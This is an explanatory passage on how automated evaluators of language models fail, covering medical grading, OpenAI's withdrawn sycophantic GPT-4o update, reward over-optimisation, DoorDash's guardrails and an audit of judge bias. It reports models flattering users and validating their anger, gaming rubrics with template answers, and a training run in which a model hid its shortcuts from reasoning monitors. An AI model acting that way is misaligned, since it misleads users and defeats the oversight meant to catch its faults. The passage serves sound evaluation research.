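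Suppose the recommended maximum dose of a drug has just been lowered, but most of the text used to train both the tested model and the evaluator gives the old one. The tested model recommends the old dose, and the evaluator marks the answer correct. If the evaluator supplies the reward in training, the tested model becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. This differs from self-preference because the evaluator would accept the wrong dose no matter who wrote the answer.

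A small comparison with physicians can easily miss such an error. If the error affects one answer in 100, a sample of 56 answers, the size of MedHELM's, has a 57% chance of not containing it. If the sample does contain it, the error adds one disagreement to the dozen or so that two physicians would normally have at HealthBench's disagreement rate.

Li and colleagues go further and say that validation based on agreement cannot, by design, detect shared errors. This is true if developers compare the evaluator only with other models, as in studies without human experts. But a physician who knows the new dose will mark the answer wrong and disagree with the evaluator. Comparison with physicians can therefore detect shared errors if it includes enough answers where such errors are likely, and if the physicians know the subject better than the models do.

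None of the 49 studies in the review tested for shared errors, so the review only infers the problem. Its estimate of the effect assumes three judges who are each wrong 15% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would be wrong 11% of the time.

The 0.6 comes from research that tested more than 350 general language models and found that two models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. This agreement rate is not a correlation of 0.6, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong on the same question. The 15% is also doubtful, since Li and colleagues base it on intraclass correlations, which don't measure accuracy. The calculation explains why a panel of similar judges may help less than expected, but it doesn't measure how often medical evaluators share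 errors.

### Ways to find shared errors

Giving the evaluator the correct answer makes it less dependent on its own knowledge. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a convincing falsehood. With a generic rubric, success depended heavily on the grading model. Detailed rubrics that stated the expected facts narrowed the gap between weak and strong graders. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the share of hard pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

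The reference has to be right for the patient, though. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, where emergency numbers, available drugs and blood-pressure guidelines differ from those in the original rubrics. They graded answers against both the adapted criteria and a plain translation. Among criteria whose text differed between the two versions, 17.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the grading unchanged. The ranking of models stayed much the same, so a leaderboard would not have revealed most of these errors.

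Planting known mistakes is a more direct test of what an evaluator misses. Farrow and colleagues took answers written by o3 and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered answers and, in 80% of their reviews, judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Under HealthBench's rubrics, an altered answer often received the same score as the original. In one example, a hundredfold error in a dose made no real difference to the score.

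These failures may come from the rubrics rather than from shared ignorance. The rubrics worked best when a criterion explicitly covered the relevant fact, but often none covered the planted error. A grader may be able to recognize a dangerous dose but have no criterion under which to mark it down. Farrow and colleagues recovered some of the missed errors by adding targeted criteria or by checking claims against retrieved medical sources, but both methods also flagged original answers. To test for shared ignorance, developers would have to plant mistakes that the tested model makes on its own and accepts as correct.

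The problem also affects HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and which uses real conversations between clinicians and models. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians reviewed every example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes OpenAI's report that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on the benchmark even when they had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists both benchmarks among the company's measures of progress. But Farrow and colleagues found that HealthBench Professional's rubrics also missed planted errors, so GPT-5.4's higher score doesn't establish that it makes fewer dangerous mistakes than doctors.

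Using an evaluator from another model family can reveal errors that one family makes and another doesn't. In the review, 27 of the 49 studies used only GPT models as judges. However, a judge from a different family can still miss errors, partly because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two judges from Google check training examples written by an OpenAI model, the judges found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations, although these numbers are very small.

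Li and colleagues build this test into *MedJUDGE*, their proposed set of requirements for medical evaluators. It has three tiers: research and teaching, support work that a person verifies, and uses that directly inform patient care, such as triage. The lowest tier recommends an evaluator from a different family, while the highest requires testing on a panel of several families. MedJUDGE also requires tests for bias and repeated checks after updates, and it limits the error rate of the whole evaluation system to 30%, 10% or 5%, depending on the tier.

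The limits are untested starting points. Li and colleagues derive the 30% limit from the physicians' best macro F1 of 0.73. They treat the remaining 0.27 as a rate of disagreement, but subtracting macro F1 from 1 does not give a disagreement rate. Nobody has yet shown that following MedJUDGE makes evaluators safer.

Patient outcomes would be the most independent check, because they don't depend on any model's or physician's judgment. MedJUDGE calls for trials in real clinical settings before evaluators inform patient care, but such trials are slow and need many patients. If an undetected error harmed one patient in 1,000, a trial would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and doctors would still have to trace the harm back to the answer the evaluator had passed.

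## How a GPT-4o update passed its tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users or agree with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

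The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its full account on May 2.

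OpenAI had treated this update as routine. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it didn't announce this one because it expected the changes to be subtle.

### What each review step showed

OpenAI's review of an update had four main steps:

| Step | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
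| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it responds | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Not published |
| Small A/B tests | A small number of users try the new model, and OpenAI compares ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

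The update presumably passed its safety evaluations, since these can block a launch and OpenAI runs them before the A/B tests. But the safety evaluations mostly covered deliberate misuse, and a sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, which it used more to track progress than to block launches.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But it was not listed as something to look for in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Company researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work had not yet become part of the release process.

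OpenAI therefore had good results from its evaluations and A/B tests, but a few experts were uneasy. It launched the update, and later described this as "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's decision to put those results ahead of the experts' concerns the biggest mistake of the episode.

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) is more sympathetic. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's first author, notes that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and he estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to weigh against the testers' impression. OpenAI hasn't said how many testers objected, or how often similar objections to earlier models had turned out to be unfounded, so it's hard to judge how strong the warning looked at the time.

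### How adding a reward can favour flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which it rates each answer using a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI still considers this signal useful in many cases, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

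A small example with invented numbers shows how such an addition can change what the model learns. A user plans to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant and asks ChatGPT for its opinion. Answer A warns her about the risk and suggests looking at the accounts first. Answer B congratulates her on her courage. The total reward is the primary signal plus the thumbs signal multiplied by its weight:

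| | Answer A (warning) | Answer B (praise) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Thumbs signal | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Total, thumbs weight 0.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Total, thumbs weight 0.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 | −0.4 |

The primary signal prefers the warning throughout, but once the thumbs signal has a weight above 0.5, the total prefers the praise.

Two changes can also have this effect together even if neither does alone. At a weight of 0.3, the thumbs signal reduces A's lead from 2 to 0.8. If another training change reduces the lead by the same 1.2 points, A still wins with either change alone but loses by 0.4 with both. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Its early assessment was that several changes in this update, including better use of memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed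 to the sycophancy when combined. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It gives the thumbs data as one example of these changes and doesn't blame it alone.

Even a narrow reversal can have a large effect on training. In GRPO, the training method Salesforce used with FARE, a group of two answers always has advantages of 1 and −1, however close their scores are, so B's lead of 0.4 would push the model towards praise as strongly as a lead of 4. OpenAI doesn't say which training method it used.

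Thumbs ratings tend to favour flattery because the rater is the person being flattered. Lambert cites a remark by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, that it matters whether a preference comes from the author of the prompt or from someone else, and that researchers have paid this too little attention. An expert comparing two strangers' spreadsheets for GDPval has no such stake. A rating given on the spot also can't reflect how the advice turned out, and OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

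Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small preference for agreement in the reward becomes a large one in the model. They assume a standard training objective, which maximises the reward but charges the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The solution is

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(β · r) / Z,

where r is the answer's reward, β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every answer that endorses it earns one point more than every answer that corrects it. The share of endorsements then grows with β:

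| β | Answers endorsing the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 83% |

The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so a model that almost never endorsed the belief would change very little. In practice, rewards also differ among the endorsing answers. At high values of β, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate even if endorsing answers receive lower rewards on average, so a model that looks fine after light training may become sycophantic after more. When Shapira and colleagues measured rewards on real models and datasets, they found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the gap predicted which way the model's behaviour would drift. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

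Replacing users' ratings with an evaluator's scores does not necessarily prevent sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that automated rubrics can also produce it if they define being supportive or courteous as validating the user and avoiding conflict. Training with GRPO then amplifies the agreement that the rubric rewards.

### When a higher reward means a worse answer

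Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. *Over-optimisation* means that further training raises the reward while the answers get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The experiment would have needed a huge number of human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and called its score the gold score. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, used most of the pairs to train smaller reward models, known as proxies, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. At first the proxy and gold scores rose together, but later the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

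The gold score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. Relative to the original model,

gold score = d · (a − b · d) when the proxy picks the best of n answers,

gold score = d · (a − b · log d) under reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b, which differ between the two methods, describe the early gain and how quickly it shrinks. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers. Picking from thousands would raise the proxy score but give a worse answer.

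Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

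A recent experiment shows the same pattern with a prompted judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, both graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench that was not in the training data. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising and reached 72%. On a similar test with science questions, the score Claude gave fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Late in training, the model was earning 95% to 98% of the available reward on its training questions, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the decline.

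Claude is not a substitute for a physician, and its scores could be consistently too high or too low. A constant bias in either judge can't make one score fall while the other rises, but a bias that grew as the model's style changed could. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the answers and found that they had become more uniform and template-like. Many rubrics shared general criteria, such as whether an answer was well organised. A model can satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, regardless of its content.

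The proposed remedy is to leave out a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single trick always earns a reward. With about half the criteria left out, Claude's average score late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. The peak medical score hardly changed, at 31.5%. A developer who stopped training at the peak would therefore have gained little from the method on that task, but finding the peak requires regular checks by people or a better judge.

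The GPT-4o incident may have a different cause. Gao and colleagues point out that a reward model can fail to match the labels, and that the labels can fail to match what people really want. Their experiment covers only the first problem. OpenAI's account fits the second at least as well, because if flattered users click thumbs-up, a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would still reward flattery. In that case, a larger reward model or more ratings of the same kind would not help. OpenAI hasn't published scores from different points in training, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4o's answers first improved and then got worse, as over-optimisation would predict.

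### Missing coverage and inaccurate grading

The failure OpenAI describes is that no test in its release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't report that any grader gave wrong verdicts, or say whether programs, language models or people graded the offline evaluations. The misleading A/B results came from people, who rated and used the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's account therefore doesn't support the conclusion that automated evaluators can't replace human reviewers.

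Missing coverage and inaccurate grading need different remedies. Suppose the shop has an evaluator that checks, without error, whether the support bot's answers follow the refund policy. After an update, the bot starts telling angry customers that they are right to be furious with the courier. It still states the refund policy correctly, so it passes every test. A better evaluator that checked the same thing wouldn't catch the problem. Comparing the evaluator's verdicts with human labels wouldn't either, because the people would also be judging only whether the answers follow the refund policy, and they would agree with it every time. The team needs to add a criterion that covers the new behavior. HealthBench's rubrics had a similar gap when they contained no criterion for a dangerous dose.

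Another weakness of the A/B tests was that they partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one of its A/B metrics, and the update had added thumbs ratings to the reward. A model trained to earn better ratings should do well on that metric whether or not its advice has improved. OpenAI says the tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, although nobody had asked them to look for it. This is an advantage of having people read answers without a fixed list of criteria, but a developer can't tell from "slightly off" what is wrong or how often it happens. A team can learn more by asking the tester for examples, writing test conversations based on them, and comparing the old and new models before launch. An evaluator could then score those conversations, but a person would have had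 to notice the problem first.

### Sycophancy tests after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Its other plans included an optional early testing phase and more weight on users' long-term satisfaction.

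OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, includes a section on sycophancy. OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, gave each response a score for how sycophantic it was, and used that score as a reward signal in training. It then tested the models on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy:

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
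| gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5 | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic responses less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

These are large improvements on a problem that had no release test four months earlier. But OpenAI doesn't explain the scale, say what assigned the scores, or report how often people agreed with them. In the same system card, OpenAI gives more detail about its grader for factual errors, which agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. When OpenAI's staff looked at the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to spot errors better than the reviewers did.

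OpenAI later extended its tests to related behaviour. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model that the company developed with more than 170 mental health experts. New test sets for the update included one on emotional reliance, and according to the addendum, language models grade the responses.

Using a sycophancy score as a reward is risky because the model may learn to avoid only the kind of flattery the score detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that forcing sycophancy to be subtler is a large improvement in the short term, but argues that training against one specific misbehaviour won't work in the long term.

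A case at Google shows that this can also happen with *reward hacking*, in which a model takes shortcuts to earn a high reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

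In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the other run. This run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Still, a developer who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

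Nothing in OpenAI's results indicates that GPT-5 became sycophantic in some hidden way. The drop in real conversations is better evidence than the offline scores because it doesn't depend on a fixed set of messages. But if OpenAI measured that drop with the same scoring method it used in training, the measurement would miss the same subtle cases. A stronger check would have people who were not part of the conversations read a sample of GPT-5's answers, including some the evaluator had scored as free of sycophancy.

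## How DoorDash checks a support assistant in production

OpenAI recognised the flattery in GPT-4o only after the update had reached users. Many faults first appear in real conversations, so developers keep evaluating a model after release. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the delivery company DoorDash did this for a chatbot that helps its couriers, known as Dashers. The 2024 system, which has since changed, separates two jobs that evaluators also do at Netflix: checking messages before delivery and monitoring quality afterwards.

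A Dasher with a delivery problem describes it to the chatbot, which summarizes the conversation and searches for similar resolved cases. It then writes a reply based on the help articles that solved them. Some replies sounded convincing but had no support in the articles, often because the model had learned outdated or wrong information about DoorDash from public websites.

### Checks before and after delivery

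DoorDash's *guardrail* checks every reply before the Dasher gets it. The company first tried a sophisticated model for this, but it was too slow and expensive. The replacement starts with a cheap program that measures how similar the reply is to passages in the articles. If the reply closely matches a passage, it goes straight to the Dasher. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the articles support the reply, and whether it fits the conversation and follows company policy. If the reply fails, the chatbot can try again or pass the Dasher to a human agent.

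The similarity check probably has the same weakness as counting shared words. A reply that reverses an article's meaning by adding "not" is still very similar to the article, so it could pass without the language model checking it.

The second evaluator, which DoorDash calls LLM Judge, scores transcripts afterwards. It can't help the Dasher who received a bad reply, but it can show the team what to fix:

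| | Guardrail | LLM Judge |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before the Dasher sees the reply | After the conversation |
| What it looks for | Support in the articles, fit with the conversation, compliance with policy | Correct article, accuracy, language, coherence, relevance |
| What follows a failure | Another attempt or a human agent | Changes to articles, search or prompts |
| Where people work | Agents take over conversations | Reviewers read a random sample of transcripts |

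People also read thousands of transcripts to work out what LLM Judge should measure. Newly found problems go into a set of tests that every prompt change must pass.

An evaluator that scores whole conversations can find problems that a check on a single reply misses, but its findings help only if somebody acts on them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used simulated customers to study an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic gate reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Many defects in the study involved several turns. For example, an agent could lose track of which order the customer was confirming.

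The agent's model judge had detected many of these problems, writing 114 notes about faults in the cart or order confirmation across 220 conversations. But its rubric had no category for these faults, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The gate also wasn't connected to the judge's scores.

### The improvements DoorDash reports

Jia and colleagues say the guardrail cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance issues by 99%. These are the company's own figures. The account doesn't describe a comparison group, such as Dashers who used the chatbot without the guardrail over the same period, or explain how DoorDash counted hallucinations. If it used the guardrail to count them, the total would leave out any the guardrail missed.

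*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, describes how DoorDash moved much of the checking to before release. One language model plays a customer, with a personality and a goal taken from past transcripts, and others grade the chatbot's behaviour pass or fail. DoorDash can run more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes. People label a sample of conversations, and the team revises each evaluator's instructions until the evaluator catches enough of the failures people found without raising too many false alarms. Staff still read cases to find new problems, and read the failed ones to work out the causes.

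DoorDash used this system to change how the chatbot receives information about a case. Hallucinations in simulation fell by 90%, and Warne and colleagues say the result carried over to production. They say changes go live through an A/B test, which would provide a comparison group, but they report no results from one. The team monitored live conversations with the same evaluations it had used to improve the chatbot, which raises the same doubt as OpenAI's sycophancy scores.

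### When most flags are false

Even a fairly accurate evaluator raises mostly false alarms when bad replies are rare. Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 replies, of which 1% are bad. The evaluator catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

| | Bad replies | Good replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Passed | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

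Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged replies, about 15%, are bad. This is because the evaluator wrongly flags a small share of good replies, and there are 99 times as many good replies as bad ones.

If the evaluator blocks what it flags, the number of bad replies reaching users falls from 1,000 to 100, provided that the replacements are good. That is a 90% reduction, the same as DoorDash's figure for hallucinations, but it doesn't account for the good replies that are blocked, 5.5 for every bad one caught. If every blocked reply leads to a transfer to a human agent, the agents get 4,950 unnecessary conversations. Blocking is then worthwhile only if a bad reply does more than 5.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary transfer. This may well be true of wrong advice after a traffic accident but not of a clumsy greeting.

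The same evaluator looks more useful for choosing which replies people read. At a minute per reply, reviewers would find 900 bad replies in about 98 hours by reading all the flagged ones, compared with about 1,500 hours by reading at random. The flagged replies don't include the 100 bad ones that the evaluator missed, so reviewers also need a random sample like DoorDash's. As an estimate of the failure rate, the share of replies flagged (5.85%) is nearly six times too high, but a small sample of human labels can correct it.

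As the chatbot improves, a smaller share of the flagged replies are bad. If only 0.1% of all replies were bad, the evaluator would flag 5,085, and fewer than 2% of those would be bad. At the original rate of bad replies, catching every one would raise the bad share of the queue only from 15% to 17%. Cutting false flags from 5% to 0.5% of good replies would raise it from 15% to 65%.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the company's evaluators flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model reexamined the flagged failures and did not confirm 94% of them. The second model could be wrong too, but the flags were taking up analysts' time without leading to improvements. MagicSchool's evaluators don't block replies, so the burden fell on the review queue.

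DoorDash chose a judge model to suit each evaluator and rewrote many rubrics so that an answer failed only for clear or pervasive problems. For most evaluators, it also ran the same judge up to five times and raised a flag only if every run failed the answer. On a benchmark of 2,482 artificial cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the confirmed problems among them rose from 24 to 43.

Requiring unanimous verdicts normally means missing more bad answers. In the example above, requiring three independent runs to agree would reduce false flags from 4,950 to about 12, but it would also reduce the number of bad replies caught from 900 to 729. Real runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so both changes would be smaller. To guard against missed failures, MagicSchool tested its evaluators on 570 artificial cases with blatant faults. The evaluators caught all of them, but this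 is little evidence that they would catch subtler faults.

A team can measure an evaluator's false positives before letting it block anything. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how DoorDash tested a filter for the photos that Dashers and customers exchange. In a two-week trial, the filter ran on every image, and staff reviewed the flagged images and a sample of the others. They found so many false positives that the company rejected the filter.

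### Criteria that change as people read

Tests before release use fixed questions, so the team can write down in advance what a good answer contains. Live conversations have no reference answers, and users ask about things that weren't in the test set, such as a new promotion or a storm that has closed half the restaurants in a city. An evaluator that agreed with human reviewers on last month's conversations may do worse on this month's.

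The evaluator can also change. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. MagicSchool had to investigate before it could tell that the answers had not become worse.

People's standards change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool that helped them write criteria and build evaluators. They were checking a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*.

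Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those where *most* of the entities were proper nouns. Another participant said of such decisions, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

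The study had nine participants and one short task, so it is too small and short to show how long criteria keep drifting. The criteria might settle after a few more hours of grading. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's output, which changes with a new model or prompt.

Criteria drift makes old human labels less useful for checking an evaluator. Suppose reviewers of the shop's support bot at first approve any reply that states the refund policy correctly. After reading a few hundred replies, they decide that a reply must also tell the customer what to do next. An evaluator that matches the first batch of labels perfectly now applies the wrong standard, and comparing it with those labels again won't reveal the problem. The team has to relabel some of the old replies or label new ones.

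DoorDash uses a model judge to grade 2,000 sessions a day of Ask DoorDash, a newer assistant that helps customers choose restaurants and groceries, according to Xu, Flores and Jain (2026) in *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)*. People write the rubrics, label the sessions used to adjust the judge, and audit its verdicts. When a rubric changes, they label new sessions and adjust the judge again. Many requests have no single right answer, so the rubrics describe what successful sessions have in common, such as restaurants that fit the customer's budget. Still, a substantial share of the failures the system flags turn out to be mistakes by the judge or gaps in the recorded session.

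Asking a model to update the rubric can cause correct outputs to fail. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a model reviewed a hand-written rubric and added requirements that the task did not include. The share of correct outputs that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Only revisions that deleted criteria were safe.

### What checking costs

Checking an output can cost more than producing it. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), a small OpenAI model converted 1,802 files from one database system to another for about $1.20, and judging the results cost about $3. The judge was a larger model, so the ratio would be different for other pairs. But a support evaluator may also have a lot to read, since it needs the conversation and the relevant articles as well as the reply.

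One verdict may not be enough either. In another of the group's database experiments, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. If the judge saw each item twice and was equally likely to depart from its usual verdict each time, it did so about 9% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 8,800 of the 99,000 good replies in the earlier example. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this noise but multiplies the cost.

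The simplest way to save money on evaluators that run after the conversation is to score a random sample. Scoring 2,000 of the 100,000 replies cuts the cost by 98%. At a 1% failure rate, the sample would contain about 20 bad replies, enough to notice if the rate doubled but not if it rose to 1.2%. A fault that affects one reply in 10,000 would have an 82% chance of not appearing in the sample. Sampling doesn't work for a guardrail, because every reply left out of the sample would reach a user unchecked.

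A guardrail can instead keep the expensive evaluator for doubtful cases, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4. The average cost per reply is then

cost of the cheap check + share sent on × cost of the expensive evaluator.

DoorDash's SafeChat system checks messages between Dashers and customers. The company first used a free filter and two language models, then trained its own small model on about 10 million data points collected over several months. According to Pereira, the small model now handles 99.8% of messages by itself, usually in under 300 milliseconds. The rest go to a more precise language model and can take up to three seconds.

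Most of those messages are plainly harmless, so they are easy to clear. Judging whether a reply is right can be much harder. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a two-stage system matched the best language-model judge on seven sets of evaluation data at 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, describes a case where the cheap judge was close to guessing. To keep accuracy high, the system had to send 92% to 100% of items to the expensive judge, so it saved almost nothing.

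Simple rules cost even less to run, but they make crude mistakes. Grynets and colleagues used a filter to check 29 drafts for fixed text patterns. It missed 31% of the drafts it should have blocked, including one with a bank account number in lower case. It also blocked 31% of the harmless drafts, sometimes because an order number looked like a card number. A second evaluator could overturn those wrong blocks, but if the first check passes 20% of bad replies, the whole system can't catch more than 80%.

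## An audit of 21 judges for agreement, consistency and bias

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published an audit of 21 models as judges. The models came from nine providers and ranged from the small Qwen 3 8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They ran each model on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench and collected about 541,000 judgments.

All 21 are prompted judges, so the results don't apply to trained evaluators such as Selene Mini or FARE. FARE-8B, for example, comes from the base version of Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest position bias in the audit. Salesforce's training may have reduced that bias, but only a separate test of FARE-8B could show whether it did.

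### How the audit worked

The audit followed three protocols:

- *Agreement*: each judge gives one verdict per item, and the researchers compare it with the benchmark's label.
- *Consistency*: 17 of the judges evaluate every MT-Bench and JudgeBench item three to five times, with the answers in both orders.
- *Bias audit*: all 21 judges compare MT-Bench's answers in both orders, and the researchers also record how long the answers are.

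*Test-retest reliability* measures how closely a judge's verdicts match when it repeats the same evaluation. Norman and colleagues treat each run as a rater and calculate reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. Alpha is 1 when every run gives the same verdicts.

The formula for position bias is

position bias = | share of verdicts in which the first answer wins − 0.5 |.

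Since each pair appears in both orders, the better answer comes first half the time. A judge that ignores the order therefore chooses the first answer in half of its verdicts, and one that chooses it in 60% has a position bias of 0.10. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places.

Norman and colleagues measure length bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. A correlation of 0 means length doesn't help predict which answer wins.

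Every judge received the same prompt and ran at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in most of the models that offer it, to keep the comparison even. These models might do better with full reasoning, especially on JudgeBench.

### Why 84.9% agreement became a kappa of 0.511

These are the results for seven of the judges, with each judge's rank among the 21 in brackets:

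| | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) | 0.873 (6) |
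| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
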